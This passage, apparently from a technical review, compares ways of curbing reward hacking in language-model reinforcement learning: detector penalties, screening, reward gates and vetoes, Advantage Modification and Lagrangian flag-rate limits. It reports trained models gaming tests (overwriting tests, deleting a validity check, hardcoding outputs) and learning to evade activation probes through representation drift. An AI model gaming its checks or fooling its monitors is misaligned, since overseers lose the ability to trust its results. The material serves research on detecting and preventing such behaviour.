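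Settings with higher dominance had fewer runs that ended in hacking or collapse (correlation −0.65). But higher dominance also went with more negative *representation drift* (correlation −0.24), a sign that the policy has learned to evade a probe. Drift is the probe's score on the trained model's activations minus its score on the original model's activations for the same text, so a negative value means that the probe rates the same answer as less suspicious after training. Wong and colleagues conclude that a detector needs enough weight to suppress hacking, but not so much that the policy mainly learns to evade it.

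The first half of that conclusion has better support than the second. In a linear fit, a correlation of −0.65 accounts for about 42% of the variation in outcomes, while a correlation of −0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation in drift. Dominance is also a crude measure of a detector's influence. Hacks are almost absent in the first 20 steps, so nearly all the penalties included in the measure are false alarms. A detector that flagged answers at random would have high dominance and give no protection. Dominance is therefore much more useful for comparing settings of one detector than for choosing between detectors.

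Light penalties did not stop the policy from hacking. At half weight or with the strict threshold, it learned to hack as if the detector weren't there, without first learning to evade it. Average rewards explain this well enough. With the standard probe at half weight, a hack still earns 0.75 on average, while honest work earns 0.30.

Screening eliminated representation drift in the probe runs, but some of them still ended in hacking because the policy found hacks whose text the probe had scored low from the beginning. Screening didn't help in the runs with judges. The normalization example suggests that drift disappeared because screening leaves flagged answers out of the comparison between answers. With a penalty, two equally wrong answers get different advantages if only one is flagged, so training directly rewards anything that avoids the flag, including a change in activations.

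### The collapse into wrong answers

With a probe and the heaviest graded penalty (a weight of 2), 40% of runs collapsed into answers that were wrong but not hacks, such as a function that returned its own input.

This roughly matches the rule about giving up, which says that honest work stops being worthwhile once the average penalty on it exceeds the solve rate. Wong and colleagues don't report the probe's average score on honest answers, but its false-alarm rates set a lower limit. About 40% of honest answers score above 0.29 and nearly 10% above 0.48, so the average must be at least 0.13. At a weight of 2, honest work loses at least 0.26 on average, which is more than the initial solve rate of 0.2. A wrong answer that the probe scores near 0 loses almost nothing, so its expected reward is higher. At a weight of 1, honest work can still have the higher expected reward.

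The prediction gets the direction right but is too pessimistic, since 60% of these runs did not collapse. One likely reason is that 0.2 is only an average. On problems the policy solves more often, honest work can earn more reward even at this weight, so updates on those problems push against collapse. The policy also has to produce a low-scoring wrong answer by chance before training can reinforce it.

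Wong and colleagues describe a run whose collapse matches the example of eight failures even more closely. Training kept reinforcing wrong answers that had escaped the penalty, until correctness and penalties both fell to zero about 250 steps in. By then the answers in each group had nearly equal rewards, so no advantages remained to push the policy back toward solving problems.

The collapsed probe runs also had the largest representation drift, averaging −0.62, compared with −0.24 in ordinary runs with the standard probe penalty. So the policy was both writing harmless-looking text and shifting its activations. Two of the 12 collapses did not come from a detector. Those runs gave partial credit for the share of tests passed, and their answers grew until they hit the length limit.

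### Heavy penalties with a more accurate probe

Jiang and colleagues used graded penalties with weights up to 10 and saw no such collapse, so a weight of 2 isn't dangerous in itself. They trained Qwen3-8B for 120 steps on programming problems, including some with faulty tests that only a shortcut could pass. The prompt allowed shortcuts such as printing the expected outputs. They tried two kinds of probe. Their own probe reads the model's activations while it writes its answer. A *self-report probe* instead adds a question about whether the model responded truthfully, and reads the activations at the reply.

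| Weight λ | Cheating among passing answers: own probe | Cheating among passing answers: self-report | Honest passes per attempt: own probe | Honest passes per attempt: self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 81.6% | 81.6% | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 52.5% | 9.5% | 17.3% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 38.8% | 23.1% | 20.7% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 4.4% | 27.4% | 28.5% |

At a weight of 2, on a training set without the faulty problems, cheating fell from 85.1% to 2.4% with their own probe and to 15.5% with the self-report probe. In this environment too, light penalties left most of the cheating in place and heavier ones removed most of it, but honest work increased as cheating fell.

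The detector is the most likely explanation for the difference from the collapsed runs. The average penalty on honest answers is λ times their average detector score, so a weight of 10 is harmless if honest answers score close to 0. Before reinforcement learning began, both of these probes separated shortcuts from honest answers to the same problem almost perfectly, whereas Wong and colleagues had trained theirs on unrelated examples of deception. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, also report good results with an accurate probe. In a test on 553 answers, it caught every hacked answer and raised 14 false alarms. When they used it to guide the training of GPT-OSS-20B, hacking stayed near zero for twice the original training length.

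Results after 120 steps can mislead, though. When Jiang and colleagues continued the runs with a weight of 1, cheating fell to 0.0% with their own probe but was 50.9% with the self-report probe. At a weight of 10, cheating stayed below 1% with both kinds of probe.

### What screening leaves in the data

Four runs ended in hacking despite screening with perfect labels, which Wong and colleagues traced to their narrow definition of a hack. An answer that overwrites the tests but also solves the problem doesn't count as a hack, so it stays in the data and earns full reward. Training on these answers reinforces the habit of overwriting tests. In the run they show, such answers and failed attempts at hacking eventually made up most of the data left after screening. A policy that overwrites the tests in nearly every answer will hack whenever its solution is wrong.

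One way to avoid this is to lower the detector's threshold so that it also flags attempts. Wong and colleagues tried this in a medical chat environment, where the hack is to agree with a patient's mistaken guess. The standard probe penalty had no effect there. Screening with a lower threshold and easier questions reduced hacking by 22 percentage points, to the level of training without the loophole, and lowered accuracy by about one point. The probe flagged 48% of honest answers at that threshold, so the method discards a lot of good data. The result did not hold in a third environment, where the model invents facts to make biographies more detailed. Hacking fell by only 9 points, and runs without screening did slightly better.

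Neither screening nor a penalty helps against a kind of hack that the detector never flags. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, tested such a case with an arithmetic puzzle in which Qwen3-8B must reach a target using each given number once. The model returns both a solution and the function that tests it. The detector flagged every answer that replaced the test with a trivial one, and nothing else. Under a penalty, the model stopped doing that, but in about 26% of attempts it deleted the check that each number appears only once. The result was similar for every penalty size they tried. In six smaller environments, almost all the hacking under either screening or a penalty was of the undetected kind.

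Their alternative keeps flagged answers at full reward but controls which parameters those answers update. They add two small sets of neurons to the model. Unflagged answers update both sets and flagged answers update only one, which the developer deletes after training. In the arithmetic task, the model hacked in up to 38% of attempts during training and almost never after the deletion. Its solve rate in a version without loopholes was about 16 points higher than before training. The undetected hacks never spread, probably because the detected one already earned full reward and switching would not have increased it. Because detected hacks keep their full reward, the policy could also come to hack in every attempt, which would leave it no honest answers to learn from. Ward and colleagues deliberately chose environments in which penalties fail, so we can't infer from their results how often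 penalties fail in practice.

### Advantage Modification

All the penalties so far depend on the answer's own score or flag. *Advantage Modification*, which Wu and Tang proposed in April 2026, compares each answer's score with the other scores in its group. It takes four steps.

1. Find a "shortcut" direction in the model's activations. Wu and Tang average the differences between 60 pairs of sentences about taking or refusing a shortcut, none of them about programming.
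2. Measure how far the activations for each answer point in that direction.
3. Convert this to *z*, the number of standard deviations above the group's average.
4. Reduce the reward *r* of answers with a positive *z*, and only then compute the advantages.

They tested two versions of the last step, with a weight α:

- additive: *r* − α*z*
- multiplicative: *r* × (1 − ασ(*z*))

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0.5 at *z* = 0 toward 1. Answers at or below the average keep their reward, so the policy gains nothing by pushing its score below the average. They chose α = 2 after trying several values on Phi-4-mini. They measured hacking with the loophole open and solving with it closed.

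| Model | Hacking: no penalty | Additive | Multiplicative | Solving: no penalty | Additive | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% | 64.8% | 24.9% | 1.2% | 4.2% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9% | 47.8% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.0% | 47.9% | 18.1% | 11.5% | 13.2% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2% | 44.0% | 16.0% | 14.0% | 16.2% | 24.5% |

The multiplicative version was clearly better on all four models. Wu and Tang say this is because it concentrates the penalty on answers with high rewards, while the additive version also penalizes answers with low rewards. Another reason may be that the additive version can leave hacking more rewarding than failing honestly. When *z* = 1, it reduces the reward for a hack from 3.5 to 1.5, which is still more than the 0.5 that an honest failure gets for compiling. The multiplicative version reduces it to −1.6.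 With α = 1, the multiplicative version would reduce it only to 0.94, which is also more than the honest failure gets. Consistent with this, hacking on Phi-4-mini was still at 84.0% with that weight.

Using relative scores also weakens the additive penalty as hacking spreads, because a hack stands out less when more of the group are hacks. If all hacks score alike and all honest answers score alike, a hack's *z* is 3.9 when it is the only hack in a group of 16 and 1 when half the group are hacks. At α = 2, the additive penalty stops pushing hacks below honest failures once hacks make up about 31% of the group.

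A relative score also penalizes some answers when no hacking occurs, because some answers are always above average. At α = 2, the multiplicative formula takes away at least the whole reward of any such answer, even a correct one. This did surprisingly little harm in training without the loophole, where Phi-4-mini solved 15.0% of test problems with the multiplicative version and 15.2% with no penalty. The additive version lowered this to 12.7%.

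A penalty based on Claude 4.5 Haiku, which was asked only a general question about whether the answer exploits the evaluator, reduced hacking to 31.6% on Phi-4-mini and 23.6% on Llama-3.2-3B. These rates are lower than those of the additive version of Advantage Modification on both models, and 7 to 9 points higher than those of the multiplicative version. Because the judge and the shortcut direction are different detectors, this comparison can't separate the effect of the formula from that of the score. The two versions of Advantage Modification use the same score, and multiplying instead of subtracting lowered the hacking rate by 28 to 40 points.

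## Gates and vetoes that cancel the task reward

A policy can make up for a subtracted penalty by collecting more task reward. Suppose an agent earns one point for each of five subtasks and loses two points if it is flagged. An agent that cheats on all five and is flagged ends with three points, while an honest agent that completes two ends with two. A penalty of five would fix this, but a false alarm would then take the honest agent down to −3. A binary gate avoids both problems by multiplying the task reward by zero when the agent is flagged, so the agent ends with zero whether it earned five points or two.

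Points from a lenient judge can also offset a failed check. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes GRPO training in which a program checked each output and a language-model judge added points for quality. An output that lacked the required function got nothing from the check. A judge score of 0.4 with a weight of 0.5 would still give it a reward of 0.2, and if the rest of the group averaged less than that, training would reinforce a broken output. The paper recommends setting the judge's score to zero whenever the check fails.

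Researchers were multiplying rewards together before they used the method against reward hacking. *How to Train your Quadrotor* (2020) proposed it for flight control, where it needed little tuning and gave more consistent results than adding. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (Kim and Seo, 2024) built a reward for language models from length, repetition and relevance, and also found that multiplying worked better. Neither paper used a misbehavior detector.

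### How far the gate should close

A *soft gate* shrinks the task reward gradually as the detector's misbehavior score rises. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to estimate the probability *a* that an answer is genuine, and multiplied the reward by *a*^γ. At γ = 1, an answer with *a* = 0.9 keeps 90% of its reward and one with *a* = 0.2 keeps 20%. At γ = 3, they keep 73% and 0.8%. Raising γ therefore reduces the reward for hacks, but also for honest answers that look slightly suspicious.

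One test was a coding task in which models could hardcode outputs or tamper with the tests. After ordinary training, Llama-3.1-8B did so at a rate of 56.9%. The gate cut this to 18.4%, and success on held-out tests rose from 37.1% to 38.4%. Retraining the reward model on the same examples of hacking, without a gate, cut the rate only to 32.3%. So the gate reduced hacking more than the extra data alone did, but this comparison doesn't test whether subtracting a penalty with the same detector would have worked as well.

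Some soft gates never close completely. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) multiplies a reward for good reasoning by a separate factor for each of four kinds of low-value step, and keeps every factor above zero so that no single kind can cancel the reward. That makes sense for rambling, but it leaves an incentive to hack. If the gate always lets through 30% of a reward of 1, a hack that the detector catches every time still earns 0.3, which is more than honest work earns on average on any problem with a solve rate below 0.3.

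*Countdown-Code* (2026) gives some evidence for canceling more of the reward. Hacking in its environment requires editing a file, so comparing files catches every hack. The paper subtracts a flat penalty from the reward for each detected hack. A penalty equal to the full reward leaves a hack with zero reward, which is equivalent to rewarding the true task. As the penalty grew, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also hacked less on benchmarks it hadn't trained on, with the rate falling from 38% to 15% on one and from 14% to 3% on another.

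In tasks with many steps, a gate can cut the remaining reward further with each violation. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) does this with a method called Constraints as Terminations. Each violation forfeits all later reward with probability δ, which multiplies the expected later reward by 1 − δ. If δ is 0.25, four violations leave an expected 32% of a reward that arrives at the end. For a hard constraint, δ can reach 1, so a single violation forfeits all later reward. Soft constraints keep δ lower, which lets the policy explore and recover from a mistake.

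### When gating and multiplying are the same rule

If the task reward is either 0 or 1, subtracting λ*s* only from attempts that passed is equivalent to multiplying the reward by 1 − λ*s*. Under both rules, a failure earns 0 and a success earns 1 − λ*s*. Li and colleagues proved this equivalence for penalties on answer length, and the algebra is the same for a detector's score. A judge that examines only passing submissions and takes away their reward is therefore a gate, even if the code subtracts a penalty.

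When the weight λ is above 1, the factor 1 − λ*s* can become negative. A flagged hack then gets a lower reward than an honest failure, as a developer would want, but so does a correct solution that the detector flags by mistake.

The equivalence does not hold when the task reward is continuous, such as the score from a learned reward model, because the developer has to choose a cutoff for "passed". Suppose the cutoff is 0.50 and the penalty is 0.30. An answer with a task reward of 0.49 is not penalized, while one with 0.51 ends up with 0.21, so the policy can gain by doing slightly worse. Multiplying both task rewards by 0.7 instead gives 0.343 and 0.357, which keeps them in the right order.

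Li and colleagues tested this by training chat models with several cutoffs. With every cutoff, the task reward ended below that of standard GRPO, and answers became shorter than the original model's. Multiplication matched standard GRPO on task reward while still controlling length. Their cutoff was on the task reward, whereas a binary gate for hacking has its cutoff on the detector's score. That cutoff also creates a jump, since a tiny increase in the score can cancel an answer's whole task reward. But unlike a soft gate, a binary gate doesn't reward small reductions in the score away from the cutoff. We can't tell from their experiment whether the jump or this missing incentive matters more for a detector.

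Their analysis also shows a weakness of soft gates on easy problems. If every answer in a group gets full task reward, the answers differ only in length, and any answer longer than average gets a negative advantage, no matter how small the penalty weight is. They dropped such groups from training. If the penalty used a detector's score instead of length, the policy would learn only to lower that score on these problems, as it does under a graded penalty when every answer fails.

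### The sign error

Multiplying the task reward by zero when the detector flags a response lowers the reward only if it was positive. Some developers give +1 for passing and −1 for failing. Under that scheme, a flag raises the reward for a failure from −1 to 0, so a policy that can't solve a problem earns more by triggering the detector.

This mistake is easy to make because, without a detector, GRPO gives the same advantages whether failure earns 0 or −1. The choice matters once a gate acts before normalization. In the running example, changing the reward for failure from 0 to −1 leaves the hack's average reward at 0.10 but lowers honest work's average from 0.315 to 0.9 × (0.35 − 0.65) = −0.27. Even a perfect detector wouldn't help on hard problems, because a hack that is always flagged earns 0, while honest work averages below 0 whenever the solve rate is below 0.5.

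In the earlier group of 16, with three solutions, twelve honest failures and one flagged hack, the flagged hack should have an advantage of −0.48. If failures score −1 and the gate sets the hack's reward to 0, its advantage is +0.71, so training reinforces a hack that the detector caught. If nobody solves the problem and one of the 16 failures is flagged, that failure's advantage is +3.87.

The same problem can appear in other forms:

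- A reward model trained on pairwise comparisons can produce negative scores. In Beigi and colleagues' formula, a suspicious answer with a negative score would gain from the gate.
- Constraints as Terminations cancels future reward. If an agent is losing points at every step, a violation ends its losses.
- The gating factor itself can be negative. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, multiply a correctness reward by a second model's estimate of the probability that a human wrote the answer. They warn that if a developer transforms this estimate into something negative, the policy can lose reward by being correct. The logarithm, for example, turns a probability of 0.5 into −0.69, while a wrong answer stays at 0.

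Damani and colleagues use the probability itself, which is always positive. On a number puzzle with a deliberately faulty checker, their method raised true accuracy from 20% to 60% with little hacking, while a model trained on the checker alone ended up hacking it.

The table compares three ways of handling a flag when failure earns −1.

| Attempt | Reward before the flag | Multiply by 0 | Remove only positive reward | Replace with −1 |
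|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution, no flag | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Hack, flagged | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Failure, no flag | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Failure, flagged | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

A *one-sided veto* removes only positive reward. It takes away the bonus for a flagged failure, but a flagged hack that passes still earns 0, which is more than an honest failure earns. With pass/fail rewards, the simplest fix is to set the reward for failure to 0 before multiplying. Replacing the flagged reward with −1 instead has the same effect on the advantages.

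### A veto that removes only gains

The one-sided veto is more useful when zero means average. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained the image generator FLUX.2-dev with a reward model that predicts which images people prefer. They inspected 205 failures of a trained model and found two recurring exploits: adding garbled text, and drifting toward photorealism when the prompt asked for another style. They then used a vision-language model to check images for both.

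They convert each preference score to *z*, the number of standard deviations above or below the batch average, so many images have a negative score. An ordinary gate would lift every flagged image with a negative score up to the average. Ban and colleagues instead use

*z* − *v* × max(*z*, 0)

where *v* is 1 for a flagged image and 0 otherwise. A flagged image at +1.5 drops to 0, and one at −0.8 stays there. The veto doesn't push exploits below average. Because it lowers the batch's mean preference score, a vetoed image even ends up slightly above the new mean.

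Ban and colleagues insist that avoiding a flag should earn nothing. In group-based training, penalizing flags instead of rewarding their absence doesn't achieve this, because a penalty of 1 for every flagged image and a bonus of 1 for every clean one differ only by a constant, which disappears when the algorithm subtracts the mean. A more useful test is whether an image with nothing to lose still gains by avoiding the flag. It does if the detector's result is a separate term in a sum, since a dull picture with no lettering then gets as much credit from the text detector as a good picture with correct lettering. Under the one-sided veto, an image with below-average preference gets the same reward with or without a flag. A gate also removes the gain, provided failure earns 0.

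They compared the two designs by asking Gemini-3.5-flash how often it preferred the trained model's image to the original model's.

| Preference model used in training | Detector added as a separate term | One-sided veto | No exploit detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 52.6% | 63.5% | 64.2% |
| PickScore | 41.9% | 57.1% | 58.1% |

The veto clearly beat the sum, including when GPT-5.4 served as a second judge. But the last column shows that the veto didn't improve on leaving the detectors out. It changed the kind of win more than the number of wins. Clean text accounted for 9% of wins with the veto and 3% without. Each result comes from a single random seed, so only the large gap between the veto and the sum is worth relying on.

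### Several constraints at once

A developer who knows of several exploits can multiply the task reward by one factor for each. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this with a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a judge marks as met or unmet. An answer's reward is normally the share of criteria it meets. During training, a judge compares the highest-scoring answer with a reference answer written by GPT-4.1. If the highest-scoring answer exploits a loophole, the judge can add a constraint against it. In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the model returned Python code because the rubric required only "a script". The new constraint required a broadcast script.

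The reward then becomes

*r* × *c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₘ

where *r* is the share of criteria met and each *c* is 1 if the answer respects an anti-hacking constraint and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a checklist has ten items, one of them a constraint, and an answer violates only that one. A plain average gives it 0.9, while the product gives it 0.

When Li, Song and colleagues replaced the product with a weighted average, Qwen2.5-7B did worse on all three benchmark suites. It scored 80.8 overall on the instruction-following test InfoBench, compared with 82.9 under the veto. The differences were small, and the benchmarks measure answer quality rather than how often the policy exploited the checklist.

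### Summing criteria or requiring them together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the clearest comparison between summing criteria and requiring several to be met at once, because it keeps the criteria fixed and changes only how they are combined. The criteria concern the quality of medical advice and none comes from a misbehavior detector, so the results apply to reward hacking only by analogy.

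Under the usual rule, each criterion *i* has a weight *w*ᵢ, and *m*ᵢ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets it. The reward is

Σ *w*ᵢ*m*ᵢ / (sum of the positive weights)

limited to the range from 0 to 1. Criteria that describe a fault have negative weights. An answer that misses the crucial decision can recover the points with easy extras, such as a reminder to drink water.

The paper's method, *ProRubric*, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical protocol. Let *h*ᵢ be 1 if criterion *i* holds, which for a fault means that the answer avoids it. A group *k* counts only if all of its criteria hold:

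*M*ₖ = product of the *h*ᵢ in the group  
*W*ₖ = sum of the |*w*ᵢ| in the group  
reward = Σ *W*ₖ*M*ₖ / Σ *W*ₖ

This changes how much the policy gains by getting better at one criterion. If the criteria hold independently, with probabilities *p*ᵢ, the marginal gain is

(*W*ₖ / Σ *W*) × product of the other *p*ⱼ in the group

Suppose three criteria in a checklist of twelve equally weighted ones are grouped. The triage decision (how urgently the patient needs care) is right 10% of the time, and the other two criteria are each met 90% of the time. Under the sum, improving any of the three has a marginal value of 1/12, or about 0.083. Under grouping, the marginal value is 0.25 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.2025 for the triage decision and 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0225 for either of the other two. The policy therefore gains nine times as much from improving the triage decision, which it usually gets wrong, as from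 improving a criterion it usually meets.

ProRubric also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a *failure clause*, which names a condition such as delaying urgent care. If the answer meets that condition, the group fails regardless of what else the answer contains. The judge then returns one verdict per group.

The paper trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and measured its *coverage* and *appropriateness*. Coverage is the score on detailed checklists like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

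| Reward for Qwen3-4B | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Criteria summed | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same checklist, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| ProRubric with partial credit per group | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 33.5 | 36.9 |

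Training on the sum raised the measure it optimized but cut the other measure by more than half. The model trained on the sum answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, while the ProRubric model met both in 5,300 characters. Before training, an editing test on the model's answers had shown that the sum created bad incentives.

Answer length alone doesn't explain the drop in appropriateness. Shortening answers by 42% left appropriateness at 27.1, and changing the weights left it at 25.3. A KL penalty restored appropriateness only when the penalty was strong enough to stop the model from learning much. Grouping the same criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the drop.

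The results give weaker support for an all-or-nothing rule. Partial credit within groups did about as well, and so did a single overall score for the whole checklist. Scoring each criterion separately and adding up the results did worse. ProRubric also remained 17 points below the untrained model on appropriateness. The paper attributes this to ProRubric still adding up rewards across groups, so including more material can still earn more reward. In that analysis, ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, against 3,000 for the untrained model.

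Summing is also not harmful in every domain. In science, grouping the original wording recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for the rewritten groups. In creative writing, appropriateness rose by 16 points under the plain sum, though the paper does not establish why.

The analogy suggests that a developer with a hack detector should not add the detector's result to any sum in which the policy can offset a penalty by earning easy points. It doesn't show whether the gate should be soft or binary.

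### Lost signal and canceled honest work

Canceling rewards makes more of them equal, and the policy learns nothing from a set of sampled answers that all get the same reward. When ProRubric put all its criteria in a single group, about two-thirds of its sets had identical rewards, which probably explains the lower coverage. The formula for the marginal gain predicts this kind of problem. If two of the three criteria in the example were each met only 10% of the time, improving either would have a value of only 0.02, because failing the other would usually void the group anyway.

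A gate based on a hack detector loses the most learning signal after hacking has spread. Suppose 90% of a policy's attempts are hacks, the detector catches them all, and the remaining attempts succeed 20% of the time. Under a binary gate, each attempt then has a 2% chance of earning a reward, and 72% of groups of 16 have no rewarded attempt. A veto with a negative floor loses less signal because it scores hacks below honest failures. A group then gives no learning signal only if all 16 attempts are hacks, which happens 19% of the time. However, the veto also creates a stronger incentive to give up. A gate therefore seems better suited to preventing hacking from the start of training than to reversing it later.

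Under a gate, a correct solution loses its entire task reward if the detector wrongly flags it. If three of 16 honest answers solve a problem and the detector wrongly flags one of the three, that solution gets an advantage of −0.38, the same as a failed answer, while the other two get +2.65. Multiplying several constraints together makes such losses more common. If each constraint has an independent false-alarm rate of 5%, an honest answer passes all of them 77% of the time with five constraints and 60% of the time with ten.

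Some false alarms come from applying a veto where the behavior isn't a fault. Photorealism, for example, is an exploit when the prompt asks for a cartoon but not when it asks for a photograph. Ban and colleagues had a language model decide in advance which vetoes applied to each prompt. When they instead applied every veto to every prompt, the win rate fell from 63.5% to 55.9% with the Arena reward but hardly changed with PickScore.

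Li, Song and colleagues found a similar dependence on accurate constraints. Two stronger models both agreed with 95.2% of the judge's decisions about hacking when the reference answer was available, but with only 65.3% when it was not. A policy trained with the less reliable constraints scored 77.4 on InfoBench, while one trained on the original checklist with no veto scored 81.2. The policy with the less reliable constraints did better on Arena-Hard, a harder chat benchmark, scoring 4.4 against 2.0.

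## Limiting the flag rate with constrained reinforcement learning

With a penalty, the developer has to choose the weight λ, and with a veto, the floor −*v*. In constrained reinforcement learning, the developer instead chooses the highest acceptable flag rate, and training adjusts the penalty weight until the policy stays within that limit.

### From a limit to a penalty

Textbooks describe reinforcement learning as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of situations, the actions available in each, the probabilities of what happens next, and a reward. A *constrained Markov decision process* adds one or more costs, each with a limit on its average. With a single cost, the problem is

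maximize *R*(π) subject to *C*(π) ≤ *d*

where *R*(π) is the average task reward of policy π, *C*(π) is its average cost, and *d* is the limit. If a flagged attempt costs 1 and any other attempt costs 0, the average cost is the flag rate. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, use yes-or-no costs for this reason, since a developer can then state the limit as a percentage.

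The standard way to solve such a problem is to combine the reward and the limit in one expression, the *Lagrangian*:

*L*(π, λ) = *R*(π) − λ(*C*(π) − *d*), with λ ≥ 0

Training changes the policy to raise *L* and the *multiplier* λ to lower it. For a fixed policy with a flag rate above *d*, a larger λ always lowers *L* further. If the flag rate is below *d*, *L* is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals the task reward. To do well against the worst λ, the one that makes *L* lowest, a policy must therefore respect the limit, and the best policy is the one that earns the most task reward within it. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to treat constrained reinforcement learning as a special case of training against a worst-case objective.

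The slope of *L* with respect to λ is *d* − *C*(π). Moving λ downhill gives the update

λ ← max(0, λ + α × (flag rate − *d*))

where α is a step size. Suppose the limit is 0.12, α is 0.5, and a quarter of all attempts are hacks. The detector from the running example, with *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, then flags 30% of attempts, so λ rises by 0.09 at each update. Once the flag rate drops below 12%, λ starts to fall.

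Between updates of λ, this is an ordinary additive penalty. Each attempt's total reward is its task reward, minus λ if the detector flags it, plus λ*d*. The λ*d* term is the same for every attempt, so it cancels when the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward.

At a solve rate of 0.35, the earlier arithmetic gives a break-even weight of 0.81. When λ is below that, hacking earns more reward on average than honest work, so hacks spread, the flag rate exceeds the limit, and λ rises. When λ is above it, honest work earns more, so hacks die out, the flag rate drops toward 10%, and λ falls again. λ should therefore settle near the break-even weight without anyone having to measure *q*, *t* or *f*.

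At that weight, hacks and honest attempts earn the same, so the reward no longer discourages the remaining hacks, and the policy can keep hacking up to the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) calls the final λ a *shadow price*, meaning the reward gained per unit of increase in the limit. In the example, raising the limit from 12% to 13% allows 1.25 percentage points more hacks. Each hack earns 0.65 more task reward than an honest attempt, so these extra hacks raise the average task reward by about 0.0081, which is 0.01 times λ.

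The same paper proves that, with a KL penalty and the best policy for each λ, the average cost never rises as λ increases, so a developer can find λ by binary search. The paper runs this search on a frozen model by reweighting answers the model has already produced, then uses the resulting λ to choose among new answers. A developer could estimate a starting λ for training the same way, though samples from an untrained policy may contain too few hacks for a good estimate.

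### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) established this approach for language models. *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset paper from a few months earlier, had already trained a language model with an adaptive multiplier and refers to *Safe RLHF* for the details. *Safe RLHF* aimed to make a chat model both helpful and harmless, but these goals often conflict. For example, refusing to explain how to commit a crime is harmless but unhelpful.

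Annotators for earlier systems usually chose which of two answers they preferred overall. Dai and colleagues had annotators judge separately which answer was more helpful, which was more harmful, and whether each was safe. They trained a *reward model* on the helpfulness judgments and a *cost model* on the harm and safety judgments. The cost model gives harmful answers a positive score and harmless ones a negative score, so zero is a natural limit. Annotators agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

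Dai and colleagues started from the requirement that every answer have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning can't readily guarantee that for every possible answer, so they limited the average cost instead. They tracked this average with a moving average and updated the logarithm of the multiplier λ, which keeps λ positive. They also divided the combined loss by 1 + λ, so that a large λ shifts the balance between reward and cost without making the whole update larger.

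Safe RLHF trained Alpaca-7B for three rounds. The share of answers to its evaluation prompts that people labeled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also rated the final model as much more helpful. These gains can't all be attributed to the Lagrange multiplier, because each round also added new human judgments, and the later rounds added prompts that had drawn harmful answers from the previous model.

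A better test of the multiplier is the comparison with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved performance on one goal at the expense of the other. In GPT-4's comparisons of the answers, weights of 1 and 2 did better than these but worse than the adaptive multiplier.

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin et al., 2026) found almost no difference between a fixed weight and a limit when using them to reduce reward hacking. It reconstructed the reward that a trained model seemed to be optimizing, split it into features, and identified those that were unusually strong in known examples of hacking. It then either subtracted the hacking part with a fixed weight or put a limit on its average. In one test, the gap between the reward model's score and a trusted score fell from 1.86 to 0.41 with the fixed weight and 0.45 with the limit. In another, needless refusals fell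 from 23.4% to 8.2% with the fixed weight and 8.8% with the limit. A well-chosen fixed weight can apparently do as well as a multiplier, so the multiplier's main benefit is that nobody has to search for the weight.

### When group normalization distorts the multiplier

*Safe RLHF* did not use GRPO, whose division by the spread causes an extra problem for a multiplier. Girgis and colleagues show that if a developer first combines reward and cost and then normalizes, the cost's effective weight is

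λ × (spread of the costs) / (spread of the combined reward)

When every attempt in a group fails, the division cancels the multiplier λ, just as it cancels a fixed weight. Lowering λ therefore has no effect on that group, even if the flag rate is well below the limit.

Their remedy, like that of *GDPO*, is to normalize the task reward and each cost separately before combining them. They compared this with normalizing after combining in a small grid world, where an agent has to reach a goal without stepping on lava or letting its battery run low, with a limit of 1% on each violation rate. When they normalized after combining, both rates fell to nearly zero early in training and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. With separate normalization, the rates rose toward 1%, as shadow-price theory predicts. Using the whole allowance is efficient in the grid world, but with a hack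 detector it means more hacks.

In a rare direct comparison of limits and a gate, Girgis and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan routes on a driving benchmark. In one run, they used the benchmark's own score as the reward. This score is a product, so a collision or a departure from the drivable area sets it to zero. In other runs, they set a limit of 1% on each of three violations.

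| Training | Score, real scenes | Score, synthetic scenes | Stays in drivable area, real scenes | Progress, real scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
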